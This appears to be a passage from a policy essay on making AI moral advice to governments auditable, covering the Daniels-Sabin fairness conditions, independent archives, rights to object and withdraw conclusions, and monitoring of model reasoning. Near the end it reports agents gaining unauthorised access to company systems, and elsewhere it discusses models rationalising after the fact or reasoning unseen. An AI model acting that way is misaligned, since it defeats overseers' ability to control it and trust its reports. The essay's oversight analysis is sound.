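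In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone argues that courts and agencies have the same duty to defend their reasoning when they use AI, though AI sometimes makes the duty harder to meet. Cofone's example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s relied on a machine-learning program to flag possibly fraudulent childcare-benefit claims. A parent who doesn't know why an algorithm flagged a claim has nothing specific to dispute. A transcript would give the people affected more to dispute, but the government would still have to adopt the reasons as its own and defend them.

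Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, worked out in the 1990s what this could involve in health care. Insurers and health services have to decide which treatments to fund, and fair-minded people disagree about the principles, such as how much priority the sickest patients should get. Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions under which people could accept a decision as fair without agreeing on the principles:

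1. Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would recognise as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
4. Regulation: someone makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

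None of these conditions depends on what the person who decided was thinking. The adviser's argument for the larger population could meet the first two even if the model wrote it after choosing an answer. Residents might then have reason to go along with the plan while still believing the smaller population is better.

But contesting a reason is pointless if the decision doesn't depend on it. Suppose a resident shows that the argument from total welfare fails, and the government replies with a new argument for the same plan, which the adviser wrote overnight. The resident could go on winning arguments for years without changing the plan. In a court, a successful appeal can change the outcome whatever the judge privately thought. The government would similarly have to commit to suspending the plan if its published reasons fail, and to starting the process again before relying on new ones.

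The relevance condition also has a drawback. It would prevent a government from acting on an argument that only a superior mind could follow, even if the argument were correct, because ordinary people couldn't recognise its reasons as relevant. People who hope that AIs will make moral discoveries beyond human understanding might find that unacceptable. Others would reasonably reply that a government should not reorganise millions of lives for reasons it can't explain to any of the people affected.

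### What an audit needs from institutions

*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes explaining how an AI system works from authorising its use. Even a well-understood system may lack monitoring, accountability, a way for people to contest its results or a way to revoke permission to use it. An AI's moral conclusion needs similar arrangements.

An archive independent of the operator should hold the complete deposit for at least as long as the policy is in force. The archive should also decide who may see it, because the operator could admit friendly reviewers and turn away the rivals who have most reason to look for mistakes. Trade secrets need not keep rivals out, since they could read the transcript and run the model on the archive's premises. Government secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* warns that classification already makes it hard to confirm that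 the US executive can justify its national security decisions, and that AI is making this harder.

Courts usually hear only people with a direct stake in a case. That rule would be too narrow for moral objections, since an outsider may be the first to notice an assumption that all the residents share. It would also exclude future people and animals, who can't object, so auditors might appoint advocates for them. Hostile critics should have standing too, for the reasons Longino gives, although someone will have to decide who should not.

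An objection achieves little unless someone has to answer it. Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about particular posts. The company has agreed to carry out the board's rulings and to respond publicly to its broader recommendations, which it may reject. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, draws on her experience as a board member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. A moral audit could also require public replies to objections and add a deadline. It would need a way to handle large numbers of machine-written objections, perhaps by grouping those that make the same point and requiring one answer to each group.

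Finally, somebody must have the power to withdraw a conclusion, as journals retract papers. Withdrawing it does little good if policies based on it continue unchanged, so the archive should list every decision that relied on it. Some decisions can't be undone. If the region adds 10 million people and a critic then finds a fatal flaw in the argument, nobody can go back to the smaller population without terrible harm. The government could therefore expand in stages and leave time for objections before each one.

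### What exists in late 2026

The nearest existing rules are about safety and legal evidence. Korbak and colleagues asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories report this to the AI Office, which oversees such models. Signing the code is voluntary. From these reports, the regulator learns something about how readable a model's reasoning is in general, which would help an auditor decide how much weight to give a transcript. But the reports don't give residents or rival experts access to the reasoning behind any particular recommendation, or oblige anyone to answer their objections.

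Lawyers are also starting to treat the records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, as evidence. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* explains that organisations have to keep these records under two different sets of retention periods, and that their choices about what to log determine, years in advance, which questions people can later use the record to answer. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and a proposed US rule of evidence, Rule 707, are both pending. No court order has yet directly tested how to authenticate an agent's log. Someone auditing a moral transcript would also need a way to authenticate it, since an operator could edit the file before depositing it.

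In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that stop people from scrutinising it. They begin with incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems at OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. People investigating such an incident want to know what the agents were trying to do, and an explanation written afterwards is a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

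The argument applies to some uses of moral advice more than others. A government that is willing to defend a conclusion with its own published reasons could do without the adviser's original reasoning, just as courts do without a record of the judge's hunches. But residents who are asked to accept a conclusion because the adviser is wise would need a record of that reasoning. If the model reasoned without writing, they and any auditor acting for them would have much less evidence of how it had used its judgement.
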